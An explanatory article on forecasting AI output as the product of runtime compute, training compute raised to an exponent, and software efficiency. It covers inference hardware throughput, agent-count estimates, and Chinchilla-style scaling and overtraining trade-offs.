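# How runtime compute, training scale and software multiply into AI output

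## What the decomposition says and where it comes from

Forecasters often estimate how much work AI systems will do by multiplying three quantities: the computing power used to run them, the computing power used to train them, and the efficiency of their software. This method grew out of attempts to predict when human-level AI might arrive. Economists and AI researchers now also use it to study economic growth and how much AI could speed up research, including research on AI itself. It applies mainly to large language models, which power chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. These models take in text and produce text, code or instructions for other programs.

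### Training a model and running it

A language model is a long list of numbers, called parameters, and a fixed recipe for combining them with an input. The input is split into tokens, pieces of text about as long as a short word. The model computes the next token from the tokens so far, adds it to the text and repeats. This work consists of multiplications and additions, each counted as one floating-point operation, or FLOP. (FLOP/s, operations per second, measures a chip's speed.) In a simple model, each parameter takes part in about one multiplication and one addition per token, so a model with 100 billion parameters needs about 200 billion FLOP for every token it processes.

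Training sets the parameters. The developer runs the model over a large body of text, compares its prediction of each next token with the actual one, and adjusts the parameters slightly to improve the prediction. This takes about three times as much compute per token as running the model, because the computer has to work back through the calculation to find the right adjustment. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, gives a small example of a model that needs 3.1 × 10^8 FLOP per token to run and trains for 300,000 steps on 25,000 tokens each. That makes 7.5 billion tokens and, at three times the compute per token, about 7 × 10^18 FLOP for the training run.

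Training compute (T) is this one-off total. Runtime compute (I), which many sources call inference compute, is what the finished model uses whenever it runs. The model's owner can load the file of parameters onto as many machines as the budget allows, and each group of machines then runs its own copy. According to Epoch AI, developers commonly train a frontier model on tens of thousands of GPUs, the chips that do most of this arithmetic, while a running copy needs only a few dozen.

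### The product and its growth rate

The decomposition reads:

Y = I × T^c × S

Y is AI output, the useful work of a stated quality that deployed AI systems complete in a given time. I is the runtime compute they use in that time. T is training compute, which in forecasts usually means the compute used in the largest training run so far. S is software efficiency, meaning how much a fixed amount of compute achieves thanks to better algorithms, data and methods of running models. Strictly, the equation also needs a constant to convert FLOP into finished work, but the constant cancels when we compare two years.

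With twice as much runtime compute, the owner of a model can run twice as many copies and, if there is work for them, get twice as much done. The rest of the formula, T^c × S, is AI output per FLOP of runtime compute.

Training compute appears in the decomposition because of the training-runtime trade-off, which means that developers and users can reach the same performance with more training compute and less runtime compute, or the reverse. For instance, a developer can overtrain a model, which means training a smaller model on more data than would minimise training compute. Overtraining takes more training compute to reach a given performance, but the model then needs less compute each time it is used. In the other direction, a user can let a weaker model attempt a problem many times and keep the best answer. The exponent c is the number of orders of magnitude (factors of ten) of runtime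 compute that one more order of magnitude of training compute saves. With c = 1, a training run ten times larger cuts the runtime compute for a given job to a tenth. With c = 0.5 it cuts it to about a third, and with c = 0 it saves nothing. Epoch AI's earlier work suggests that c is around 1, with substantial uncertainty.

Logarithms turn the product into a sum, so growth rates add:

g(Y) = g(I) + c·g(T) + g(S)

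A hypothetical company runs a model that fixes 1,000 software bugs a day, and c is 0.5. Over the next year it doubles its runtime compute, switches to a model with four times the training compute, and doubles its software efficiency. The extra runtime compute brings the daily total to 2,000. Because c is 0.5, quadrupling training compute multiplies output by the square root of four, which is two, so the new model brings the total to 4,000. The software gain then brings it to 8,000. Counted in doublings, the growth is 1 + (0.5 × 2) + 1 = 3, or a factor of eight. If c were 1, the same changes would bring the total to 16,000.

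The rule holds exactly for doublings, orders of magnitude and continuous growth rates, but not for ordinary yearly percentages. The company's three inputs rose by 100%, 300% and 100%, for which the sum gives 350%, but output rose by 700%. A continuous rate of 40% a year means growth by a factor of e^0.4, or 1.49, after twelve months. Much of the literature quotes continuous rates, and a reader who takes them for ordinary percentages will underestimate the growth.

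### What counts as output

Tokens are the easiest thing to count, but they are a poor measure of Y. A larger model uses more FLOP per token, so if Y were measured in tokens, a bigger training run would often lower output per FLOP, which is the opposite of the effect in the formula. Many current models also generate thousands of tokens of intermediate reasoning to produce the two-line answer the user wanted.

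Completed tasks are a much closer measure of output, provided that somebody sets the quality standard first. Epoch AI's example of output is "lines of code of a certain quality". Without the quality requirement, the cheapest model that produces any code at all would rank highest. For the bug-fixing company, Y might be the number of fixes per day that pass review and break nothing else.

Adding up output from different tasks requires a common unit. The *Takeoff speeds report*, the full-length version of a 2023 study by Tom Davidson for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), proposes the remote human worker. If people and AI systems together make as much progress in a month as 1,000 remote workers would have made without AI, their joint output is 1,000 remote-worker equivalents. Davidson prefers to measure the two jointly because it may be impossible to separate their contributions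 as long as they depend on each other. For example, if output is the number of people multiplied by the number of AI systems, it falls to zero without either, so there is no way to calculate the AI's share. The formula's Y is therefore clearest when AI does a task from start to finish.

Revenue differs from output because it also depends on price. If the bug-fixing company doubles its output and competition halves the price it can charge, its revenue doesn't change. Epoch AI leaves out price effects when it derives the formula, so a revenue figure can test the formula only after those effects are accounted for.

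AI's value to users differs from what they pay for it. Davidson (2023), in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, cited estimates of $10–100 billion for the AI market of the time and noted that the effect on GDP might be larger. He estimated that AI would have to add about $500 billion a year to world GDP before it had automated even 1% of cognitive tasks. AI output can also grow faster than its value, because work such as building a house takes materials and machinery as well as thought. If the number of human-level AI systems went from 100 billion to a trillion, the formula would show ten times the output, but according to the long report, GDP might rise by much less than a factor of two.

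### From training runs to working copies

The idea grew out of forecasts that covered only training. Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report, usually called Bio Anchors, forecast when someone would be able to train an AI that transforms the economy. According to Davidson's long report, Cotra used analogies with biology and trends in machine learning to estimate how many FLOP such a training run would need with 2020 algorithms. She then projected the size of the largest training run by multiplying dollars spent, FLOP per dollar and a software multiplier. The multiplier is 2 if today's algorithms need half as much compute as 2020 algorithms to train the same system. Forecasters call the product of physical compute and software efficiency "effective compute".

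In Cotra's central projection, each of the three factors at first grows at a continuous rate of about 28% a year. The rates add up to 84%, or 0.36 orders of magnitude, a year. This is the same arithmetic as in the decomposition, applied only to training. The forecast was for the date when the largest training run would be large enough, and it did not include how many copies anyone could then afford to run.

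Davidson had to account for how many copies of an AI could run, because he wanted to know how long it would take to go from AI that could automate a fifth of cognitive work to AI that could automate all of it. An AI that can do half of all cognitive tasks replaces hardly anyone if there are only enough chips to run one copy. He therefore treats a task as ready for automation when some training run has been large enough to produce a model that can do it and there is enough runtime compute to replace everyone who does it now.

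Davidson calculates how many copies of an AGI could run on the machines that trained it. He defines AGI, artificial general intelligence, as AI that can do practically all cognitive tasks as well as a human professional. Suppose AGI takes 10^32 FLOP of effective compute to train and the run lasts four months, about ten million seconds. The machines must then deliver around 10^25 effective FLOP/s. If the developer sets aside a tenth of them for AI research, and each AGI needs 10^16 FLOP/s to work at the pace of a person, that tenth can run 100 million AGIs. Davidson considers these assumptions conservative. The number is so large almost entirely because training an AGI takes far more compute than running one copy.

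His long report describes the growth of effective compute as "playing a dual role", in which bigger training runs automate more tasks and more runtime compute supplies more AI systems to do them. The decomposition is similar, except that in Y = I × T^c × S, more training compute also raises the output per FLOP of runtime compute on tasks that the models could already do.

Davidson takes that further step in a footnote to the study's summary. He imagines a training run of 10^34 FLOP where AGI would need 10^36, and enough runtime compute for 100 billion full AGIs. Perhaps, he writes, "we get the same output as if we'd run 1 billion" of them. A training run 100 times too small then cuts output per FLOP by a factor of 100, which amounts to c = 1. In another example, in the summary's main text, a run 10 times too small needs 100 times the thinking time to compensate, which amounts to c = 2. Davidson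 qualifies both examples with "perhaps". They show that he had the relation in mind, but they are not evidence for any particular value of c.

*Takeoff speeds update crunch time* keeps Davidson's framework but updates its inputs with newer figures from Epoch AI. In this revision, effective compute grows about 12-fold a year, compared with about 2.5-fold in the original.

Epoch AI's essay on the "train-once-deploy-many" property of AI gives the relation as a formula, in which output is proportional to I × T^c. This follows from two assumptions, that twice as many copies do twice as much work and that training and runtime compute exchange at a constant rate. The formula has no separate term for software. The three-factor form combines it with an older practice, shared by Davidson and Cotra, of counting one FLOP under good software as several under bad. Using a single software term S is a simplification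 because, as Davidson points out, a new algorithm may reduce the compute needed to train a model without changing the compute needed to run it.

### Why extra chips would count twice

The owner of an AI model pays to train it once, however many copies run, whereas every additional doctor has to go through medical school. The owner can therefore justify spending far more on training one model than anybody could spend on educating one person. Epoch AI bases its argument on this difference. If the stock of chips doubles and the split between training and running stays the same, the owner can run twice as many copies of a model trained with twice the compute. Each copy produces 2^c times as much, so total output rises by a factor of 2^(1+c), which is 2.8 for c = 0.5 and 4 for c = 1. Doubling all inputs more than doubles output, which economists call increasing returns to scale.

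Something similar happens in human economies, because a larger economy can support more researchers, whose discoveries make everyone more productive. Epoch AI accepts the parallel but argues that the case is stronger for AI, because AI systems gain from new ideas as people do and can also all benefit from one expensive training run. This argument depends on c being above zero for the work in question. Epoch AI expects that each task has some amount of training compute beyond which a model stops improving at it. Past that point, more chips would only add more copies.

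At the current pace of chip production, growth in AI output depends heavily on the exponent c. According to Epoch AI's *AI scaling* page, the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024. If runtime compute and training compute both grew at that rate for three years while software did not improve, AI output would end up about 16 times higher with c = 0 and about 244 times higher with c = 1.

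## How runtime compute becomes finished work

In the formula Y = I × T^c × S, doubling runtime compute (I) doubles AI output. While serving a request, chips spend much of their time moving data rather than calculating, which affects how closely real systems follow this rule.

### From a request to an answer

Suppose a user asks a model to fix a bug and attaches 8,000 tokens of code. The model first processes all the tokens in parallel, a step called prefill. It then writes its answer one token at a time, a step called decoding. NVIDIA's *Metrics*, a guide to benchmarking terms, names two delays the user notices. "Time to first token" covers queuing, prefill and the network, and "inter-token latency" is the average gap between tokens after that.

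The rule of about two FLOP per parameter per token holds in both stages, but it counts only the parameters used for that token. Many large models leave most of their parameters unused for any given token. Kimi K2.6, an open model from the Chinese developer Moonshot, has about a trillion parameters but uses only 32 billion for each token. It therefore needs about 64 billion FLOP per token, whereas a model of the same size that used all its parameters would need about 2 trillion.

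On top of this comes attention, the part of the calculation that relates the current token to all the earlier ones. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) gives its cost in FLOP per token as

2 × (d_k + d_v) × context length × heads × layers

The model represents each earlier token by two lists of numbers, a key and a value, with lengths d_k and d_v. Each layer makes several comparisons in parallel, called heads. Because the attention compute per token grows with the length of the preceding text, doubling the length of a prompt roughly quadruples the total attention compute, while the rest of the computation doubles.

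The chips keep the keys and values of earlier tokens in a memory store called the KV cache to avoid recalculating them at every step. Kimi K2.6 compresses its cache, which adds arithmetic during decoding, but the cache still takes up about 280 megabytes for the 8,000-token request. At the same rate, a request with 128,000 tokens of context needs about 4.5 gigabytes.

### Why memory sets the pace

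The chip stores the parameters and the KV cache in high-bandwidth memory (HBM) beside the processor and must move them into the processor to use them. This hardly matters in prefill, because the chip loads each parameter once and applies it to thousands of tokens, but in decoding it has to load the parameters again for every step.

Epoch AI gives the example of the GB200 NVL72, a rack of 72 NVIDIA GPUs. At its peak, the rack performs 720 × 10^15 operations per second on four-bit numbers and reads 576 × 10^12 bytes per second from memory, so it could do 1,250 operations in the time it takes to read one byte. But a four-bit parameter takes up half a byte and needs only two operations per token, or four operations per byte, so if the rack served a single user, its arithmetic units would be idle more than 99% of the time.

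Operators therefore decode for many users at once, which they call batching. Each pass through the parameters then yields one token for every user in the batch. But each user has a separate KV cache, and the rack has to read all of them at each step. Batching reduces the parameter reads per token but not the cache reads, so memory bandwidth usually still limits decoding, even with large batches.

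FLOP/s alone can badly misstate how much a chip can do, because memory bandwidth can also limit its output. A GB300 rack offers 50% more four-bit arithmetic than a rack of its predecessor, the GB200, but has the same memory bandwidth. When bandwidth is the limit, the newer rack decodes no faster for the same batch, although it has more memory and can hold a larger batch. FLOP also don't convert into tokens at a fixed rate. According to *Heterogeneous Computing* (2026), a paper on hardware for AI agents, the ratio of arithmetic to memory bandwidth can vary substantially with the type of agent and the design of the model.

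### Kimi K2.6 on one rack and on the world's racks

Epoch AI's example has B users making requests at once, each with 8,000 input tokens and 1,000 output tokens. For each stage, Epoch AI calculates how long the GB200 rack needs to do the arithmetic and how long it needs to move the data. The rack can do both at the same time, so each stage takes as long as the longer of the two.

Arithmetic limits the speed of prefill. It takes about 1 millisecond per user, of which the 64 billion FLOP per token account for 0.7 milliseconds and attention for most of the rest. Moving the parameters, which occupy 500 gigabytes in four-bit form, takes 0.9 milliseconds for the whole batch, and writing the caches adds almost nothing.

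During decoding, the rack reads those 500 gigabytes once for each of the 1,000 output tokens, which takes 868 milliseconds in total. Reading the caches adds 0.5 milliseconds per user over the whole answer. The arithmetic also takes about 0.5 milliseconds per user, so the rack always finishes it before it finishes moving the data.

If the rack ran the stages one after the other, its memory would be nearly idle in prefill and its arithmetic units in decoding. Operators avoid this with chunked prefill, in which the rack works on the next batch's prompts while it decodes the current batch. The time for a full cycle is then whichever is longer, all the arithmetic or all the data movement:

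t = max(1.5 × B, 869 + 0.5 × B) milliseconds

In each cycle the rack produces 1,000 × B output tokens. With 100 users a cycle takes 919 milliseconds, which comes to about 109,000 tokens per second. With 869 users it takes 1.3 seconds and the rack produces about 667,000 tokens per second. Beyond that point arithmetic is the limit, and additional users only make everyone wait longer. (The essay gives the decoding arithmetic as 0.3 milliseconds per user in one place and 0.5 in the final formula. With 0.3, the turning point would be near 1,090 users.)

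Operators can also use speculative decoding, in which a small draft model predicts several tokens ahead and the large model checks all the predictions in a single pass. When memory is the limit, this triples decoding throughput for a given batch. It doesn't speed up prefill, so the overall gain is a factor of 1.6 to 2. After accounting for speculative decoding and some finer details of attention, Epoch AI puts the theoretical throughput of one rack at 610,000 tokens per second in one passage and 640,000 in another.

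Real systems are slower than the theoretical formulas predict. Epoch AI compared the formulas with 111 runs of Kimi K2.5, which appears to have the same architecture as K2.6. The runs came from InferenceX, a public benchmark by the research firm SemiAnalysis, whose *About InferenceX* describes it as independent and vendor-neutral. The formulas overestimated performance by a factor of five on average, though by less at high throughput. Epoch AI then fitted three corrections to the runs. In the fitted model, chips achieve 65% of their stated arithmetic speed and 30% of their stated bandwidth, and every step takes an extra 5 milliseconds. The bandwidth figure is low partly because it also accounts for the time chips spend sending data to each other, which the formulas leave out.

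These corrections lower the estimate for the rack to 400,000 tokens per second. The estimate is extrapolated from test systems much smaller than a full rack, but it looks about right. NVIDIA's Chinese-language benchmark page, *数据中心深度学习的推理性能*, lists 486,141 tokens per second for 72 GB200s running DeepSeek R1, a model of similar design, though on requests of other lengths. On the same hardware, it lists only 15,462 tokens per second for Llama 3.1 405B, which uses all 405 billion parameters for every token and was tested on long documents.

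By the end of 2025 NVIDIA had sold about 27,000 GB200 racks, which would produce 11 billion tokens per second at 400,000 each. Another 21,000 GB300 racks would bring the total to about 20 billion. Together these racks made up roughly 40% of the world's AI computing power in FLOP/s. The total number of tokens per second depends heavily on the length of the requests. The table's last column divides that total by 35 tokens per second, the slowest speed that Epoch AI considers acceptable to a user.

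| Input and output tokens per request | Output tokens per second, worldwide | Simultaneous users at 35 tokens per second |
|---|---|---|
| 8,000 and 1,000 | 20 billion | 570 million |
| 25,000 and 1,000 | 6 billion | 170 million |
| 128,000 and 1,000 | 500 million | 14 million |

Output falls by a factor of 40 from the shortest requests to the longest. Much of the drop is due to prefill, because the racks have to process 128 input tokens per output token instead of eight. Counting both input and output, the total falls only from 180 billion to about 65 billion tokens per second. Epoch AI assumes that every request is a single exchange that the model reads from scratch. But a coding agent makes many requests during a task and sends mostly the same text each time, so the operator can keep the KV cache between requests. The figure of 500 million is therefore probably too low for agents with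 long but stable contexts. The whole table is probably too high for the best closed models, though. OpenAI charges 7.5 times as much per output token for GPT-5.5 as Moonshot does for Kimi K2.6, and Epoch AI guesses that Kimi is significantly smaller.

### How fast capacity is growing

Epoch AI estimates that, for a fixed model and fixed request lengths, the number of tokens the world's chips can produce grows 3.4-fold a year. The estimate combines 3.4-fold annual growth in arithmetic capacity with 4.1-fold annual growth in memory bandwidth. In the long run, the slower of the two determines how fast token production can grow. Epoch AI found almost the same result for short and long requests.

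Six months later, Epoch AI's *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Li, 2026) introduced a measure for running models, the Inference Performance Index, which compares chips on memory and communication between chips as well as FLOP/s. According to *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* ("Total capacity of AI chips grew 4.6-fold in a year"), a 2026 article on the Russian technology site iXBT, the index estimates how many agent requests a chip can serve at once when each has 262,000 tokens of context already cached and adds about 1,000 new ones. The chip has to hold the long context in memory and read it at every step, but doesn't have to prefill it. On this workload a GB300 can do eight times as much as an H200, an older NVIDIA chip, although its lead in peak eight-bit arithmetic is much smaller.

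In *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, Li applied the index to all AI chips sold and found that capacity for agents grew 4.6-fold from the second quarter of 2025 to the second quarter of 2026, while capacity for eight-bit arithmetic grew 2.6-fold. Most of the difference comes from NVIDIA's Blackwell generation, which includes the GB200 and GB300. According to iXBT, these chips supplied about 73% of the capacity for agents in mid-2026 but only half of the peak arithmetic.

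The 90% range for the 4.6-fold growth estimate is 4.2 to 5.1, but it covers only uncertainty about how many chips of each type companies have bought. The index estimates what the hardware could do, without accounting for software maturity or the efficiency of particular AI models. When Epoch AI checked it with a newer AI model, Kimi K3, a GB300 reached about half the predicted throughput. The growth rate would be unaffected if every chip fell short by half, but if older chips come closer to their predicted throughput because engineers have had longer to tune software for them, capacity grew by less than 4.6 times.

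NVIDIA claims a much larger gain, with up to 20 times as many agents per megawatt on a GB300 rack as on H200s. A GB300 also draws more power than an H200, so the gap per chip would be even wider. But this is NVIDIA's own best case, for one model at one speed target, and it is weak evidence about the average chip in use.

Growth in total capacity for agents will probably slow. The chips sold in the second quarter of 2026 added 3.3 times as much capacity as those sold a year earlier. If additions keep growing at that rate, the total's growth will gradually fall from 4.6 times a year towards 3.3. The next generation of hardware also brings a smaller gain. In Epoch AI's model, the step from NVIDIA's GB300 to its VR200 is a 2.2-fold gain, compared with eightfold from the H200 to the GB300.

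The same slowdown is already further along in raw computing power. Epoch AI estimates that the total has grown about 3.3 times a year on average since 2022. The amount added each quarter grew at a rate of roughly six times a year in 2023, but only 2.5 times a year since 2024, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. They see some signs of a further slowdown, but these are not statistically significant and may reflect a lull between chip generations.

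| What is growing | Period | Factor per year | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing power of all AI chips | Since 2022 | 3.3 | Epoch AI |
| Eight-bit arithmetic of all AI chips | Q2 2025 to Q2 2026 | 2.6 | Li |
| Computing power added per quarter | Since 2024 | 2.5 | Bogaart and colleagues |
| Output tokens at fixed model and context | Projection from 2026 | 3.4 | Epoch AI |
| Capacity for agents with long contexts | Q2 2025 to Q2 2026 | 4.6 | Li |
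| Capacity for agents added per quarter | Q2 2025 to Q2 2026 | 3.3 | iXBT |

All these figures rest on estimates of chip sales, because manufacturers rarely publish unit numbers. Epoch AI infers NVIDIA's shipments from the company's revenue and prices, then compares the result with NVIDIA's statement that it had shipped 4 million Hopper and 3 million Blackwell GPUs through October 2025. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) reported that in January 2026 the world's AI chips had the computing power of more than 15 million H100s and required over 10 gigawatts of power.

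Which of these growth rates belongs in the formula depends on what I measures. If I counts FLOP, it grew 2.6-fold over the year, and better memory and communication raised output per FLOP another 1.8-fold for agents with long contexts. If I counts capacity for such agents, it grew 4.6-fold, which already includes that gain. A forecaster who used 4.6 for I and also credited the better hardware to output per FLOP would count that gain twice and overstate the year's growth by almost 80%. Both rates cover all chips, including those used for training, so they give the growth of I only if the share of chips used to run models stays the same.

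### How many workers the chips could run

*Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* (Li and Bye, 2026) estimates how many agents AI hardware can run. It counts an agent as one continuously running session of a model, such as those behind the programming tools Claude Code and OpenAI Codex. Because HBM is the bottleneck in making AI chips, the estimate starts from projected HBM shipments for 2025 to 2027 and calculates how many GB300s, or the equivalent in other chips, manufacturers could build with that memory. It then multiplies that total by the number of agents each GB300 can run at once.

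Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reports about 30 to 170 million simultaneous agents for the most capable models. An agent that never stops works 168 hours a week, 4.2 times a 40-hour work week, so these agents would match the working hours of roughly 140 to 720 million full-time employees. For Claude Fable 5, one of Anthropic's frontier models, the estimate is 30 to 60 million agents.

The often-quoted upper bound of almost 2 billion agents assumes that they run on DeepSeek V4 Pro. The same hardware can run 30 to 60 times as many agents with this model as with Claude Fable 5. Li and Bye applied DeepSeek V4 Pro's performance in serving benchmarks to their central estimate of the hardware and got 1.9 billion sessions, or the working hours of 8 billion people. The number of agents also depends on the length of their sessions. In AA-AgentPerf, an Artificial Analysis benchmark that NVIDIA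 has run with the same DeepSeek model, requests range from 5,000 to 131,000 tokens and average about 27,000. Agents with the 262,000-token contexts of the Inference Performance Index would each need far more memory.

*How Many Digital Employees Can Global Compute Power Support?* (01.me, 2026) uses different assumptions and reaches a far smaller total of 6.8 million digital employees in early 2026. Each employee produces 100 tokens per second for 40 hours a week, and the chips are busy half the time. The earlier date explains part of the gap with Li and Bye, whose estimate includes chips that will ship up to the end of 2027. The assumed speed also explains part of it. At 100 tokens per second, Epoch AI's totals for Kimi K2.6 would support between 5 million and 200 million simultaneous users, depending on request length.

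None of these counts measures AI output (Y). Li and Bye point out that the counts compare only working hours, and that agents can work much faster than people while the quality of their work varies. In November 2026, Kelly Hong of Epoch AI reported on a test of six models on the institute's own work tasks. None met its standard for employees, according to Epoch AI's *Publications* page.

### Why twice the chips do twice the work

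Suppose the bug-fixing company from the first section uses a model that needs 200,000 output tokens per attempt, and 80% of attempts pass review. To deliver 1,000 good fixes a day, the company needs 1,250 attempts, or 250 million tokens, which is about 2,900 tokens per second. Epoch AI estimates that the average rack produces 125,000 tokens per second for requests with 25,000 input tokens, so the company needs a little over 2% of a rack.

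If it rents twice that share, it can make 2,500 attempts a day. The additional copies work independently and run the same model on the same kind of bug, so they use as many tokens per attempt and pass review as often. The number of good fixes therefore doubles to 2,000, provided enough separate bugs are waiting. (Extra copies help much less when a task can't be split up or is beyond the model's ability.) The same holds for a thousand racks, since each can serve its own users as fast as the first. Epoch AI sees this as the core of the case for explosive economic growth from AI, because companies can double the number of chips every year, far faster than the human population can grow.

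Output is proportional to the number of chips only while their utilisation stays constant. By Epoch AI's simple formula, a GB200 rack with 87 users produces about 95,000 tokens per second, a seventh of its maximum. Arithmetic becomes the limit at ten times as many users. If the owner adds a second rack and divides the same users between the two, everyone gets answers slightly faster, but there is no more work to do. Many services have to keep spare capacity for busy hours, which is why 01.me assumes 50% utilisation for commercial cloud services. If utilisation stays at 50%, output still grows in proportion to the number of chips, but a provider that raises it to 75% increases output by half without adding chips. Anthropic has tried to even out demand by cutting users' quotas at peak times and rewarding use at other times.

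Faster answers also reduce total output. Nexithon Technologies' *Inference Benchmarks Are Incomparable. Goodput Is the Fix* (2026) describes results that the industry consortium MLCommons published in November 2026 for a newer system, NVIDIA's Vera Rubin NVL72. With five requests at a time, the system produced 804 tokens per second in total, or 161 for each user, and nine out of ten users saw the first token within 0.2 seconds. With 1,536 requests at a time, it produced 48,929 tokens per second, about 61 times as many, but each user received only 32, and the first token took up to 9.2 seconds for nine out of ten users. A company that fixes bugs overnight can run its chips near the higher load, but a voice assistant has to respond too quickly for that. Artificial Analysis explains that AA-AgentPerf accounts for this tradeoff by measuring the largest number of agents that a system can serve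 while meeting targets for speed and first response.

Longer contexts reduce the work that each chip can do. When Epoch AI raises the input from 8,000 to 25,000 tokens, the rack reaches its arithmetic limit at 130 users instead of 869. Memory can also run out. At 35 kilobytes per token, a GB200 rack has room for the caches of about 46,000 Kimi K2.6 requests of 8,000 tokens, but only about 1,400 of 262,000 tokens. Agents make this harder. SemiAnalysis' *Agentic inference* explains that their sessions alternate between model requests, running tools and waiting. The operator has to keep a waiting agent's cache somewhere or recalculate it later. According to SemiAnalysis, long conversations force operators to move part of the cache to slower memory or solid-state drives. If the bug-fixing company doubles its chips but also starts giving each agent a whole codebase to read, it will probably finish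 fewer than twice as many jobs.

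## Why a larger training run raises output per FLOP

A larger training run usually produces a larger model, which uses more FLOP per token. Output per FLOP rises only if the usefulness of each token grows by a larger factor than the FLOP used to generate it.

*Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann et al., 2022) used over 400 trained models to find how developers should divide a fixed amount of training compute between parameters and data. It concluded that parameters and training tokens should grow in equal proportion. A common rule of thumb is about 20 tokens per parameter. Training takes roughly 6 FLOP per parameter per token, so a model with N parameters needs about 6 × N × 20N = 120 × N² FLOP. The best model size therefore grows with the square root of training compute. With ten times the training compute, the best model has about 3.2 times as many parameters, and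 each token takes about 3.2 times as many FLOP to process.

A larger training run can easily lower the bug-fixing company's output per FLOP. Its current model needs 250,000 tokens for each good fix, counting failed attempts. Suppose a model with ten times the training compute never fails but still takes 200,000 tokens per attempt. The company then needs a fifth fewer tokens, but each token takes 3.2 times the compute, so output per FLOP falls by 60%. To break even, the new model would have to produce a good fix with 79,000 tokens. For c = 1, which means ten times the output per FLOP, it would have to use only about 8,000.

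Roberts, Cho and colleagues (2026) found the same problem in *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal*. They fitted curves to 106 small models, the largest with 901 million parameters. Every model got the same runtime compute per question, so smaller models could make more attempts, and a question counted as solved if any attempt was right. When model size followed the recommendation of Hoffmann and colleagues, results did not always improve with training compute. They improved steadily when Roberts and colleagues took the runtime budget into account in choosing the size, which meant training much smaller models on much more data.

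### Moving work from running to training

Developers can spend extra training compute in several ways without making the model larger. The simplest is overtraining, which means training on more data than the rule of 20 tokens per parameter recommends. *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?* (2024) gives two examples. Meta reportedly trained Llama 3 70B on 15 trillion tokens, over ten times the recommended amount, and the open model OLMo-7B was trained on 17.5 times the recommended amount.

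In distillation, the developer trains a large model and then trains a small one on its answers. Epoch AI lists this among the techniques that raise training compute and lower runtime compute at constant performance. Customers may only use the small model, but part of its quality comes from the large one. This helps justify using the largest training run as T even when most requests go to smaller models.

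Developers can also train a model to directly give answers that it would otherwise need search, repeated sampling or long reasoning to reach. One example is AlphaZero, a program that learns board games by playing against itself. *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (Jones, 2021) explains that AlphaZero's neural network proposes moves and a tree search improves on them by looking ahead through possible continuations. The network then learns from the games played with these improved moves. After many rounds, it can immediately propose good moves that it previously found only with a search.

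A developer can sample many answers to a problem from a language model, keep the correct ones and train the model on them, so that it succeeds more often on the first attempt. *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally* (Snell, Lee and colleagues, 2024) mentions fine-tuning methods of this type, such as STaR, which improve a model's answers without adding anything to its input.

Jones expected runtime compute to be much cheaper than training compute and was surprised at how easily one could replace the other. Jones's explanation is that a runtime search has to find a good move for only one position, while training has to improve play across all the positions that might come up. For the same reason, moving work into training makes most sense when the model will face many similar requests.

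### What overtraining costs

Hoffmann and colleagues fitted a formula to their training runs that makes it possible to calculate the price of a smaller model:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the loss, which measures how badly the model predicts the next token. N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and data. The second term is the penalty for having too few parameters, and the third is the penalty for having too little data.

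The original values of the constants turned out to be wrong. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, reconstructed 240 of the training runs from a chart and found that the published formula fitted them badly. Hoffmann and colleagues' fitting program had stopped too early, and they had rounded the constants in a way that added to the error. The corrected formula is:

L = 1.8172 + 482.01/N^0.3478 + 2085.43/D^0.3658

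Hoffmann and colleagues trained a model called Chinchilla with 70 billion parameters on 1.4 trillion tokens. Its second term is 0.0815 and its third is 0.0752, so its loss is 0.157 above the minimum. If the developer halves the number of parameters, the second term rises to 0.104, and the third has to fall to 0.053 to keep the loss the same. That takes 2.6 times as many tokens. But each token needs half as much training compute, so total training compute rises by a factor of just 1.3.

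Halving the parameter count a second time raises the second term to 0.132 and leaves only 0.025 for the third. The developer then needs 21 times the original data and 5.2 times the original training compute. At 10.7 billion parameters, the second term alone reaches 0.157, the total allowed for both terms, so below that size no amount of data is enough.

| Parameters | Training tokens | Training compute | Runtime compute per token | c for this step |
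|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 1 | 1 | |
| 35 billion | 3.6 trillion | 1.3 | 0.5 | 2.6 |
| 17.5 billion | 29 trillion | 5.2 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 10.7 billion | unlimited | unlimited | 0.15 | 0 |

The first halving of Chinchilla's size saves 0.30 orders of magnitude of runtime compute and adds 0.11 orders of magnitude of training compute, which gives c = 2.6. The increase in training compute is small because Chinchilla is close to the size that minimises training compute for its loss, and small changes in size near that minimum barely affect training compute. The second halving multiplies training compute by another four, which gives c = 0.5. Until the model has shrunk to about 33 billion parameters, each small reduction in size saves proportionally more runtime compute than it adds in training compute. Over a full order of magnitude of extra training compute, the model can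 shrink by a factor of 4.6, for an average c of 0.66.

A busy service recovers the extra training compute quickly. Halving Chinchilla's size takes about 1.8 × 10^23 FLOP of extra training and saves 70 billion FLOP per token, so the savings match the extra training after 2.5 trillion tokens. Villalobos and Atkinson (2023), in *Trading off compute in training and inference*, consider a service with 300 million users who each make one query of 1,000 tokens a day, or about 110 trillion tokens a year. At that rate, the service would recover the extra compute in little more than a week if the model were halved and in less than three months if it were quartered.

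The formula also gives a rough estimate of what Meta gained by overtraining Llama 3. To match a 70-billion-parameter model trained on 15 trillion tokens, a model that minimises training compute would need about 186 billion parameters. Overtraining would therefore have raised Meta's training compute by about 70% and cut runtime compute per token by more than 60%. These figures assume that Llama 3 follows the same curve as Chinchilla, although Meta used different data and a different design.

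The numbers depend heavily on the fit. With Hoffmann and colleagues' original, unrounded constants, a model a quarter of Chinchilla's size would need only 1.2 times the training compute instead of 5.2 times, and the minimum size would be about 3.9 billion parameters. Even in the corrected formula, the constant B has a standard error of 1,293 on an estimate of 2,085. *Ambiguous Fits* (2026), a paper on the uncertainty of such estimates, describes the grid of starting points in the standard fitting procedure as entirely heuristic. The general pattern is more secure because, with any positive constants, c is very high near the size that minimises training compute and falls to zero at a minimum size.

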